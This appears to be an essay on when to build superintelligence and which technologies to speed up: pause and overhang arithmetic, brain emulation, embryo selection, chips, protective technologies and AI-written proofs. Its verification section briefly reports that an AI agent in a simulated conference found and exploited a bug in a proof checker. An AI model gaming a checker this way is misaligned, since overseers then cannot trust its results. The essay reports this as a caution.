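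The scenario assumes that progress after AGI will be just as fast if people skip five years of groundwork. That seems optimistic, since researchers who had spent those years developing tests and theories would presumably get more out of the real system. The scenario also assumes that someone will be able to pause, but Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. If developers hurried to AGI and then failed to pause, they would have neither the groundwork nor the extra time a pause would provide. Bostrom does not recommend any policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

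### People who do not exist yet

The main alternative, which Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, also values the lives of people who might exist in the future. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so on this view it matters far more than a delay in curing diseases. *Existential Risks* expressed this as a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

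People who agree about the technology and the safety research can still disagree by decades about when to launch superintelligence, because the best time depends on what they value. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If only the lifespans of existing people count, the best wait is 8 months. If only humanity's survival counts and other dangers threaten it at 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 30 years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk to humanity from natural disasters is less than one in 870,000 a year. If those were the only other danger, the best wait would be more than 90 years.

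Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from the impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves that perspective for later work, and critics think this omission makes it misleading. Häggström (2026), in *Full Speed Ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter predicted that people would cite its calculation as vague support for acceleration and forget the assumptions. A respondent conceded that the person-affecting perspective is not a complete moral view, but defended studying it as part of a more complex one.

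That defence is reasonable. Governments usually care much more about living citizens than about people in future millennia, and more people would die of disease during a delay. But a calculation that leaves out future generations can't show that an early launch is best overall. Faster safety research is valuable from both perspectives. When k rises from 10% to 50%, the best wait in Bostrom's table falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, for a starting risk of 50%. With Binder's other numbers, the same rise cuts the best wait from 23 years to 8 and the total risk from 3.3% to 1.0%.

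### When nobody knows whether a technology helps

Many people doubt that anyone can tell whether hastening a particular technology would raise or lower the total risk. Hastening it may affect both kinds of risk, bring other technologies closer and change who is ahead, and each effect is uncertain.

Uncertainty about whether hastening a technology would raise or lower the risk reduces the expected value of acting, but seldom to exactly zero. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 55% chance that hastening a technology would lower the risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance that it would raise the risk by one point. Hastening it would lower the risk by 0.1 points on average. If the funder could first find out which is true and go ahead only if hastening would help, the average benefit would be 0.55 points. These numbers are illustrative, but when the direction is this unclear, research into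 the question can be worth several times as much as acting on a guess. If no research could settle the question in time, the funder should probably spend the money on something with a clearer effect.

### Assuming that others will choose badly

Some arguments about timing depend on predicting other people's mistakes. Drexler, for example, argues for starting dangerous research early so that society takes the danger seriously. Binder argues that a government that fears nuclear war has more to gain from a superintelligence that could protect it, so it may launch one at a higher risk than would be best for humanity. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger by making a launch just safe enough for such a government to go ahead.

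In the simple model, publishing a safety technique that hastens a launch does harm only if something better would have happened during the extra wait, such as an agreement not to launch or a more careful country launching first. Suppose the government faces a state risk of 1% a year and safety work cuts the step risk by a tenth each year, so it will launch once the step risk is down to 10%. The step risk is now 12%. Without the new technique, the government waits 1.8 years and launches at 10%. With a technique that cuts the risk to 9%, it launches immediately, which is earlier but also safer.

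Arguments of this kind therefore need evidence about what the other side would otherwise have done, and that evidence is usually thin. Acting on them can also do harm. *Superintelligence odds and ends III* quotes Bostrom comparing attempts to outwit one another to a zero-sum game, or a negative-sum one once the wasted effort is counted. A laboratory that hides safety results because it distrusts its rivals also gives them a reason to hide theirs.

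### Economic growth and education

The hardest cases are developments that speed up almost everything, such as economic growth. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, argued that fast technological development could produce very powerful machines before society has worked out how to use them well. He preferred to hasten philosophy, social science and international cooperation, and thought that people with different values could agree on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also thought faster growth was probably harmful. He argued that many people can work on building AI in parallel, whereas making it safe requires a long sequence of insights that extra money can't speed up. Others, including the AI researcher Katja Grace, thought the effect went in the opposite direction.

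Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most careful case for faster growth. Suppose each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If growth speeds up equally in all sectors, people pass through the same levels but spend less time at each, so the total state risk falls. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth leads them to regulate strictly sooner. In one illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden leap equal to ten years of growth raises that by about 0.7 percentage points.

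Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't apply if technology speeds up and safety measures don't. In one of their examples, safety improves only with the passage of time, and a permanent acceleration of technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. The effect on step risk is also ambiguous. If every dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk, but if doing many at once is more dangerous, acceleration can raise it. Total stagnation would avoid further step risk but leave people exposed indefinitely to the dangers they already face. In a 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

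For superintelligence, the dispute depends on how much of safety research would speed up with everything else. In Binder's example, the step risk is 10% at the expected date. If growth brings that date forward by a year, it avoids 0.1 percentage points of state risk. But if safety research doesn't speed up at all, growth also removes a year of preparation, which is worth about 1 point. Growth therefore lowers the total risk only if more than 90% of safety progress speeds up with it. If the state risk were 1% a year, growth would at worst leave the total risk unchanged. Tomasik and Yudkowsky's position thus makes most sense for someone who thinks that the world is fairly safe without superintelligence and that safety research can't be hurried.

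Training more engineers likewise probably speeds up AI more than safety, unless many of them go on to work on safety. Häggström faced this question in 2014, when he was helping with research towards AGI. He hoped to do more good by increasing the share of AI researchers who cared about control, and quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead's intuition that putting such people in influential positions matters more than any speed-up they cause. He admitted that he might be deluding himself. Any worried researcher who enjoys the work could make the same argument, and if a thousand of them each brought superintelligence forward by one day, it would arrive 2.7 years sooner.

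## Testing three cases: brain emulation, enhanced human minds and faster chips

Some people have wanted brain emulation or enhanced human minds to arrive before AI, and faster chips speed up nearly every route to superintelligence. Most of the arguments about hastening or delaying these three developments date from a time when AI seemed decades away, and several fail simply because AI now seems closer.

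### How to copy a brain

In The Conversation, Bostrom described how people could make a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain on a computer. They would cut a preserved brain into thin slices and scan each slice under a microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice, map the connections and give each type of neuron a mathematical model of its behaviour. Finally, a large computer would simulate the whole network. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

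*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a model that only produces the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary. The safety argument for emulation depends on this difference, because people hope that a copied brain would keep human values, and even a good imitation gives no assurance that it would.

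Scanning has made the most visible progress. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Researchers cut the poppy-seed-sized tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*). The largest mouse map took nine years and covers one cubic millimetre (Princeton University, *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is roughly 1,000 times larger than a mouse brain (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *From the BRAIN Director*).

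| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, about ten times over | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | About one million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Small samples from patients |

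Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, calculates that a billion dollars would pay for a map of a whole mouse brain if each neuron cost $10, or a human brain if each cost one cent. Software traces the neurons, and checking its work by hand still costs about $1,000 for each rodent neuron, but a new AI tool from Google reduces that work about 80-fold.

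Interpretation is much further behind. A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but it leaves out most of what determines how they affect one another. Researchers have to learn that from living animals, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Schons notes that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet there is still no good model of the worm's 300 neurons. The worm's head swings so fast as it crawls that no current algorithm can track its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do.

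Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of the brain's speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

A lifelike demonstration can therefore be misleading. In March 2026, the head of Eon Systems appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and a video of the virtual fly drew millions of views. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes it as "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming were routines built into the virtual body, which the brain model only switched on and off. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions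 about connectome models* reports that two weeks later, other researchers used a network based on a worm's wiring to move a virtual fly's body. A virtual fly's walking is thus very weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly.

Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These figures are optimistic, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not be copies of any one person.

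*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports Bostrom's point that the order in which the three technologies mature affects how much warning people get. If computers matured last, each new generation of hardware would run a somewhat larger brain, and everyone could watch the progress from worm to mouse to human. At present, interpretation looks likely to come last. Someone who worked out the rules for interpreting scans could then apply them using existing scans and computers, so the step from mouse to human could be quick.

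### Would it be safer to have emulations first?

*Superintelligence 27* sets out three possible advantages of emulation from Bostrom's 2014 book, along with his doubts about them. People understand human minds better than they would understand a new kind of AI, but they wouldn't know how a modified emulation would behave. Emulations might inherit human values, but humans are often unkind, and a copy might be accurate enough to do useful work without keeping the original person's values. Takeoff might also be slower, but a slower takeoff makes competition among several powers more likely.

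Brain emulation also has two drawbacks. Emulations would presumably go on to build AI, so people would face a second dangerous transition. And research on copying brains could produce brain-inspired AI before it produces emulations. Bostrom considered such AI especially dangerous because people could build it without fully understanding it.

Illustrative numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose that going directly to AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. With emulation first, the risk is 4% for the emulations and 5% for the AI that follows, which emulated researchers have helped to make safer:

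1 − (0.96 × 0.95) = 8.8%

So far emulation is the better choice. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the work yields brain-inspired AI before it yields an emulation, and that this carries a 20% risk:

(0.7 × 8.8%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 12.2%

Promoting emulation now does harm. The two policies are equally risky if the chance of getting brain-inspired AI first is about 11%, so the choice between them depends mostly on how likely that spillover is, which nobody knows how to estimate.

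Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with Bostrom about brain-inspired AI but was more optimistic about emulation.

| Route | Reasons to think it safer | Reasons to think it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | Easier to give it chosen values | It has no human values to begin with, and could improve very fast |
| Brain-inspired AI | Few | It is as messy as a brain but lacks a person's compassion |
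| Emulation | It inherits human values, and psychologists could screen it | It may lead to brain-inspired AI, and a transition to AI still follows |

Safety follows a J-shaped curve when plotted against similarity to the human brain. It falls as AI becomes more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply as the AI gets close to being a person. Eth thought that society would choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to copy, and that these emulations, thinking perhaps a thousand times faster than humans, would be the best researchers to work on safe AI. But if companies made the copies, they would choose profitable workers, and competition might lead them to neglect safety.

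Eth proposed hastening the development of nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living neurons. Emulation would probably need these probes, while brain-inspired AI, which is dangerous, might not, so better probes would help emulation catch up. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that automated slicing and laboratory experiments would be enough without such probes. The difficulty of recording from whole mammalian brains somewhat supports Eth's view.

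Eth's reassurance that small mistakes in an emulation might be tolerable, because brains withstand small disturbances, looks weaker now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo drafted with help from Claude, agrees about moment-to-moment thinking, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning and mood are more delicate. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a single genetic variant can change them. Most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed and so can't learn. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might start out as the right person and gradually become a different one.

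The comparison with AI has changed too. Bostrom and Eth contrasted messy brain-inspired AI with AI that programmers had designed and understood, but today's models are neural networks that nobody fully understands. Suppose we therefore raise the risk of direct AI to 20%, the same as for brain-inspired AI, and double the risk of the later transition to 10%. Emulation first then carries a risk of 13.6%, or 15.5% with the spillover included. On these numbers, having emulations first would be well worth it if the order could be controlled.

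Nobody is likely to manage that. Emulation is at least two decades away on Schons' optimistic schedule, and many AI forecasts are now a few years or less. Even with AGI to help, a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year by the 2026 memo's estimate, because growing neurons, preparing tissue and testing the method on mice take time. Each emulation would then need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold its connections in memory. At $2 per chip an hour, that is $40,000 an hour. Since the emulation would run at one to five times human speed, the same amount of work would cost 40 to 200 times what a senior professional costs. These are rough estimates, and better methods could reduce them, but AI will presumably get cheaper as well.

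The feared spillover also looks small. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Its author thinks emulation could matter mainly if the world halted AI development, and even then extra money now would help little. Suppose emulations take 12 months to build after the halt begins, the halt has a constant chance of collapsing each month, and $100 million saves 0.3 months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is greatest when the halt is expected to last 12 months:

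0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%

People who want safer AI therefore have little reason in 2026 to hasten emulation, and little reason to obstruct it, since brain maps are valuable to medicine. Emulation would become worth hastening if AI development were halted and the halt looked likely to last for decades. Evidence that AI companies were getting important algorithms from brain maps would be a reason to delay the research that supplied them.

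### Selecting embryos

In 2014, Bostrom favoured enhancing people before developing superintelligence. He wrote in The Conversation that this was worth doing even if it brought superintelligence sooner, because "a more competent breed of human" would be in charge of the transition. He mentioned genetic engineering and better institutions as ways to increase human competence.

The most practical genetic method is embryo selection. A fertility clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents choose the one with the highest score. The average gain depends on how many embryos there are and how much their predicted scores differ:

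gain = spread of predicted IQ among the embryos × how many spreads the best one is above average

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. If genetic differences account for about half of the variation in IQ, a standard deviation of 7.5 would require a genetic score that captured nearly all the relevant differences. Published scores explain roughly 5% to 10% of the variation. Because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among strangers, selecting with these scores lowers the standard deviation to between 2.4 and 3.4 points.

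| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's gain | Score explains 10% | Score explains 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

Even the right-hand columns overstate the likely gain. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect family background, and one round of fertility treatment rarely produces ten healthy embryos. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimates an average gain of about 2.5 points. Companies that sell screening now advertise larger gains from newer scores. The result for any one family is also very uncertain. In the paper's sample of large families, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

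A small rise in average IQ can produce a proportionally much larger rise in the number of people with exceptional scores. In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 135 in every 100,000 people score above 145. If the average rose by 3.6 points and the spread stayed the same, there would be about 290. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 11.5 points, there would be nearly 1,300. However, IQ is only a rough guide to who will do good research, and these people might choose to work on making AI more capable rather than on AI safety.

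Repeating the selection would raise intelligence far more. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and select again, without waiting for a child to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds with ten embryos each. But biologists first made eggs from stem cells in mice, and a genetic score that explains little of the variation in intelligence would still make the gain much smaller.

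The delay is harder to fix than the scores. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052 or 2053. The survey Bostrom cited gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, so a programme started promptly when he wrote might just have produced adult researchers in time. Some forecasters now expect superintelligence by 2030, when children conceived in 2027 would be about two. Even if it takes five times as long as these forecasters expect, superintelligence would arrive before those children finished university.

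### Linking brains to computers

Surgeons can implant brain-computer interfaces in adults, so this route avoids the wait for children to grow up. Schons reports that implanted electrodes usually record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, or roughly one in 86 million of the brain's neurons, and that inserting them damages tissue. The implants can help paralysed people communicate, but making a healthy person much cleverer is a different task. Bostrom objected in 2014 that our eyes already take in information faster than we can make sense of it, so a faster connection to the brain would not remove the main limit.

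A more ambitious idea is to make AI an extension of a person's brain, with the person supplying the wishes and the machine carrying them out. Eth pointed out that such a pair could think no faster than the person, a limit that a separate AI would not have. Interfaces would therefore need many years of development before they could affect who controls superintelligence, and there is no strong reason to hasten or delay them for that purpose.

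### Halting AI until people are cleverer

Some people accept that enhancement is too slow to arrive before superintelligent AI and conclude that AI development should be delayed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt and describe making people smarter as one of the more promising ways to use the time. They argue that controlling a superintelligence is too hard for today's researchers and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone. If they are right, a long halt without enhancement would only postpone the disaster.

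The waiting formula from the previous section helps show how much this argument depends on what ordinary researchers could achieve in the same time. Suppose AI would carry a 10% risk today, other dangers add 0.1 percentage points a year, and enhanced researchers need 25 years to grow up. Waiting adds 2.5 points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the risk from AI ends up below 7.5%, which is a modest requirement. But if ordinary researchers could lower the risk by a tenth each year, it would fall to about 0.8% over the same 25 years, and enhancement could then reduce it by less than one further point.

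Halting AI for the sake of enhancement therefore makes sense only if ordinary researchers would make little progress however long they had. Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly that, and they put the risk far above 10%, which makes waiting more attractive. But nobody has tested whether an extra 10 or 20 IQ points would solve a problem that had defeated the best researchers for decades. It might, since past breakthroughs often needed unusual ability. Progress in AI safety could equally depend on experiments, in which case more time with good tools would help more than cleverer people.

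The formula also leaves out two drawbacks of a 25-year wait. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in that time, and a safe superintelligence might have saved some of them. Governments would also have to maintain the halt for a generation, while better algorithms and cheaper computing made it easier to break. An enhancement that worked in adults would shorten the wait considerably, but it would be harder to develop because many of the relevant genes probably have their main effect while the brain is growing.

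Better genetic scores could still be a reasonable investment for a funder who thinks AI may take until the 2050s, or who expects a long halt, but they offer almost nothing to someone preparing for superintelligence in 2030. If a halt began and looked likely to hold, enhancement would become much more valuable, and it would help to have already done the basic research.

### The case against faster chips

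Faster chips, unlike the other two cases, already affect AI every year. Bostrom thought faster hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects, and *Superintelligence 27* summarises his reasons. Faster hardware brings AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. It allows brute-force methods, so developers need to understand less of what they build. It also lets smaller projects compete, and these may be less careful than the leaders.

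His remaining reason was compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up before anyone can use it for a particular purpose. If people work out how to build AGI when chips are already cheap and plentiful, they can immediately run it at great speed or in millions of copies. Such a fast takeoff gives everyone else less time to respond. Bostrom saw one possible benefit, since a single project might get so far ahead that it would not have to race anyone.

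There are also good arguments for faster chips. Cheap computers gave people the internet, which helped those worried about AI find one another. Bostrom replied that existing hardware was probably good enough for that. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same notes, answered that people could have said this at almost any time in history and would usually have been wrong. Eth added that plentiful hardware might favour emulation over brain-inspired AI, because an emulation has to simulate more detail.

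Amodei also objects that delaying superintelligence may be more dangerous than it looks. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. A hostile superintelligence doesn't explain this well, because it would probably spread too and be just as visible. Something else may therefore destroy civilisations before they build one. If so, the case for waiting could disappear, as it did in Binder's model when the yearly risk from other dangers rose tenfold. But the obstacle may lie in the past. If life almost never begins, for example, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence about the dangers of the next century. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread through space.

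Slowing chip technology would have a limited effect, because better chips add less to the growth of effective compute than higher spending or better algorithms do. If chips stopped improving while spending and algorithms kept to their trends, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9, compared with 4.6 if only spending stopped rising. A government that wants to slow AI through hardware should therefore focus more on how many chips companies accumulate than on how good each chip is. This would also sacrifice less, since better chips are useful far beyond AI.

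### When a pause builds up an overhang

Overhang is also a common objection to pausing AI. If companies stop training larger models while chips keep improving, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. If the pause lasts two years, spending stays level and chips improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, that run can use 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much compute. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute rises by a factor of (1.5 × 3)², or about 20.

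Without a halt, and with the same level spending, effective compute would have grown 20-fold over those two years anyway. Comparing the two paths shows how much of the delay survives once training resumes:

| What continues during the halt | Jump when training resumes | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2 years |
| Chips improve | 2.25 times | 1.5 years |
| Chips and algorithms improve | 20 times | None |

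In the last case, the overhang stops the pause from postponing powerful AI, but AI ends up no further ahead than it would have been without a halt. The added danger is that researchers would go straight from today's models to one trained with 20 times the effective compute, without having studied anything in between. They would have had two more years to prepare, but only with the older models.

Rising investment makes the overhang larger. If companies kept increasing their spending on chips 2.5-fold a year during the halt, the jump from hardware alone would be 14-fold, and a little under a year of the delay would remain. But their spending would depend on whether they expected the halt to end. A company that expected it to end on a known date would have good reason to stockpile chips, and could pay for them by serving its existing models to customers. A company that expected the halt to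 last would probably cancel its orders.

There is little evidence on how large such a jump would be, because no industry-wide halt has happened. The nearest example may be the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, if gw was right about the two-year backlog behind it. Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a halt than assumed in the table, if researchers could not run as many experiments. But a ban on only the largest training runs would leave most experiments untouched.

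A pause can therefore avoid an overhang if it also limits the number of chips companies accumulate and the experiments they run. Another option is to limit how fast training runs can grow after the pause. If effective compute could grow only 4.5-fold a year once training resumed, the 20-fold jump would take two years, and the whole delay would be preserved. Such a limit has to bind every leading developer, which would probably require a treaty, and someone has to enforce it when the incentive to break it is strongest.

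## Choosing what to speed up

Limiting AI development requires rivals to cooperate, whereas anyone with money can speed up a technology that makes AI less dangerous. Choosing one is hard because many candidates would also speed up AI, arrive too late or be built anyway.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues divided protective technologies into three classes. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. In AI, one example is training a model to refuse to help build weapons. A defensive technology protects people from the dangerous one without changing it. Software without security holes, for example, protects against an AI that hacks. A substitute gives much the same benefit at lower risk. For instance, a drug company might use a program that only predicts protein shapes instead of a general AI agent.

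The precedent was climate policy, in which governments promoted low-emission technologies and also regulated polluting ones. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach can sometimes work even when a harmful technology has spread widely, provided someone can foresee the effects and change the timing.

The classes differ in who has to cooperate. A safety technology works only if the developer of the dangerous system adopts it, so it gives no protection against a careless rival's system. Defensive software protects whoever installs it, no matter who built the attacker. A substitute has to be good enough for people to prefer it, and it is difficult to replace one general agent with many specialised programs.

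It is often hard to tell whether a technology is protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen gives five disputed examples, including missile shields and brain-computer interfaces. A missile shield looks defensive, but it lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces were obviously protective, and others told him they were obviously dangerous. He recommends that several independent groups assess each technology and repeat the assessment regularly.

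### A test for candidates

A funder comparing protective projects needs to know how much risk each would remove, how much it would advance AI capabilities, whether it would be ready in time, and whether someone else would pay for it. One formula combines the answers:

net benefit = chance that nobody else would do it × (risk removed × chance it is ready in time − months of speed-up × cost of a month)

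Suppose, for illustration, that a project would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, has a 60% chance of being ready in time and would bring superintelligence forward by one month. In Binder's example, losing a month of preparation adds about 0.075 points of risk, net of the state risk avoided. The project then reduces expected risk by 0.3 − 0.075 = 0.225 points. If there is an even chance that someone else would do the same work at the same time, the funder's expected contribution is half of that. The project would do net harm if it brought superintelligence forward by more than four months, or if its chance of being ready in time were below 15%.

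Nobody has such numbers for real projects, but even rough answers separate the main candidates:

| Candidate | Risk it could remove | Effect on capabilities | Ready in time? | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Potentially the most, because it acts on the AI's goals | Often large | Nobody knows how much work is left | AI companies, mainly where it improves products |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Some | Partly | AI companies and charities |
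| Security of model weights | Moderate | Almost none | Against criminals, probably; against states, doubtful | AI companies, up to the size of their own losses |
| Defensive software | Moderate | Some | The methods exist, but adoption is slow | Large software companies |
| Means of verifying agreements | Large if states reach an agreement, otherwise little | Almost none | Only if work starts before the negotiations | Very few |

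Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal a dangerous goal before release, though someone would still have to correct the goal. It could also advance capabilities, because developers who understand why a model fails can fix failures that are unprofitable but not dangerous.

Better security prevents the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and does so without making any model more capable. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can train away its safeguards for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop. Theft also eliminates the leading developer's head start, and with it the time that developer could have spent on safety. However, better security doesn't protect against carelessness by the model's owner.

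Tools for verifying agreements would let an inspector confirm, for example, how much computing power a data centre had used to train a model, without seeing the model itself. These tools have few customers until governments want a treaty, and by then it may be too late to invent them, so they are a good choice for a charity or a government research agency to support. They also illustrate Nielsen's warning about labels, because equipment that monitors computing for inspectors could help a government spy on its citizens.

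### What markets leave out

We can partly predict who will pay for safety. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that markets supply safety well when a product harms its buyers quickly and visibly. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people.

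Refrigerators show both effects. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. The switch removed the visible danger, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and addressing it required an international treaty. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, CFCs were a substitute technology, and anyone applying the test at the time would probably have approved of them.

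The security of model weights shows how the shortfall arises. Suppose a theft would cost an AI company $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion, and that $2 billion of extra security would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The company would save $1 billion on average, which is less than the security costs, so it has no commercial reason to buy it. The world, including the company, would save $11 billion on average. The numbers are illustrative, but whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company acting in its own interest will spend too little. A funder should therefore look for work whose benefits nobody can sell.

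### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Defensive software made a big advance in late 2026 through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a particular property. This used to be extremely expensive. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such work much cheaper. A language model can safely produce nonsense while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

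Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the company Theorem that produced proofs covering 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as theorems about every input below 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs. Testing alone could never cover all of these inputs, since trying every possible input of just eight bytes would take about 585,000 years at a million inputs a second.

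EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. These proofs only rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in particular test programs, whereas the seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the few weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 years. Proof length is no better as a measure of the speedup. The total is 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, even the lower figure would represent 18,000 person-years, but human experts would have looked for much shorter proofs.

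Keles mainly argues that people still have to trust everything the proof assumes. The checker confirms that the theorem follows, but someone has to judge whether it is the right theorem and whether the mathematical model of the computer is accurate. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Google DeepMind project for the messaging app Signal. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. A small team can review that many lines, which is much better than having to trust the whole program. Checkers also need scrutiny, since an agent in the simulated mathematics conference described earlier found and exploited a bug in one.

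Proofs have an important advantage over repairing bugs one at a time. Suppose a program has 100 security holes and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. The attacker will find at least one with a probability of 99%. If defenders repair 90 of the holes, the probability is still 40%. A proof can eliminate a whole type of hole at once. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

Repairs are also slow. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91% of those. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. Some reports were probably too recent to have been acted on, but finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Money for people and tools to repair bugs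 would therefore help defenders more than extra money for AI that finds them.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says verification is still rare because tools are missing, costs are high, and organisations don't adopt the verified code. AI has greatly reduced the cost. Verifying compiled machine code helps with the missing tools, because one processor model covers programs written in many languages. But neither change gets an organisation such as a hospital to replace its old software, so a funder would now probably achieve more by paying for adoption than for more proofs.

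Verification tools can also help train more capable models, because a proof checker gives an automatic score and models improve fastest at tasks with automatic scores. Anthropic also reports that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing security holes made it better at exploiting them. The company expects defenders to benefit more in the end, as they did from fuzz testing, which also helped attackers at first. That may be true of well-funded software, but less so of old equipment that nobody updates.

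### Replacing the internet's cryptography

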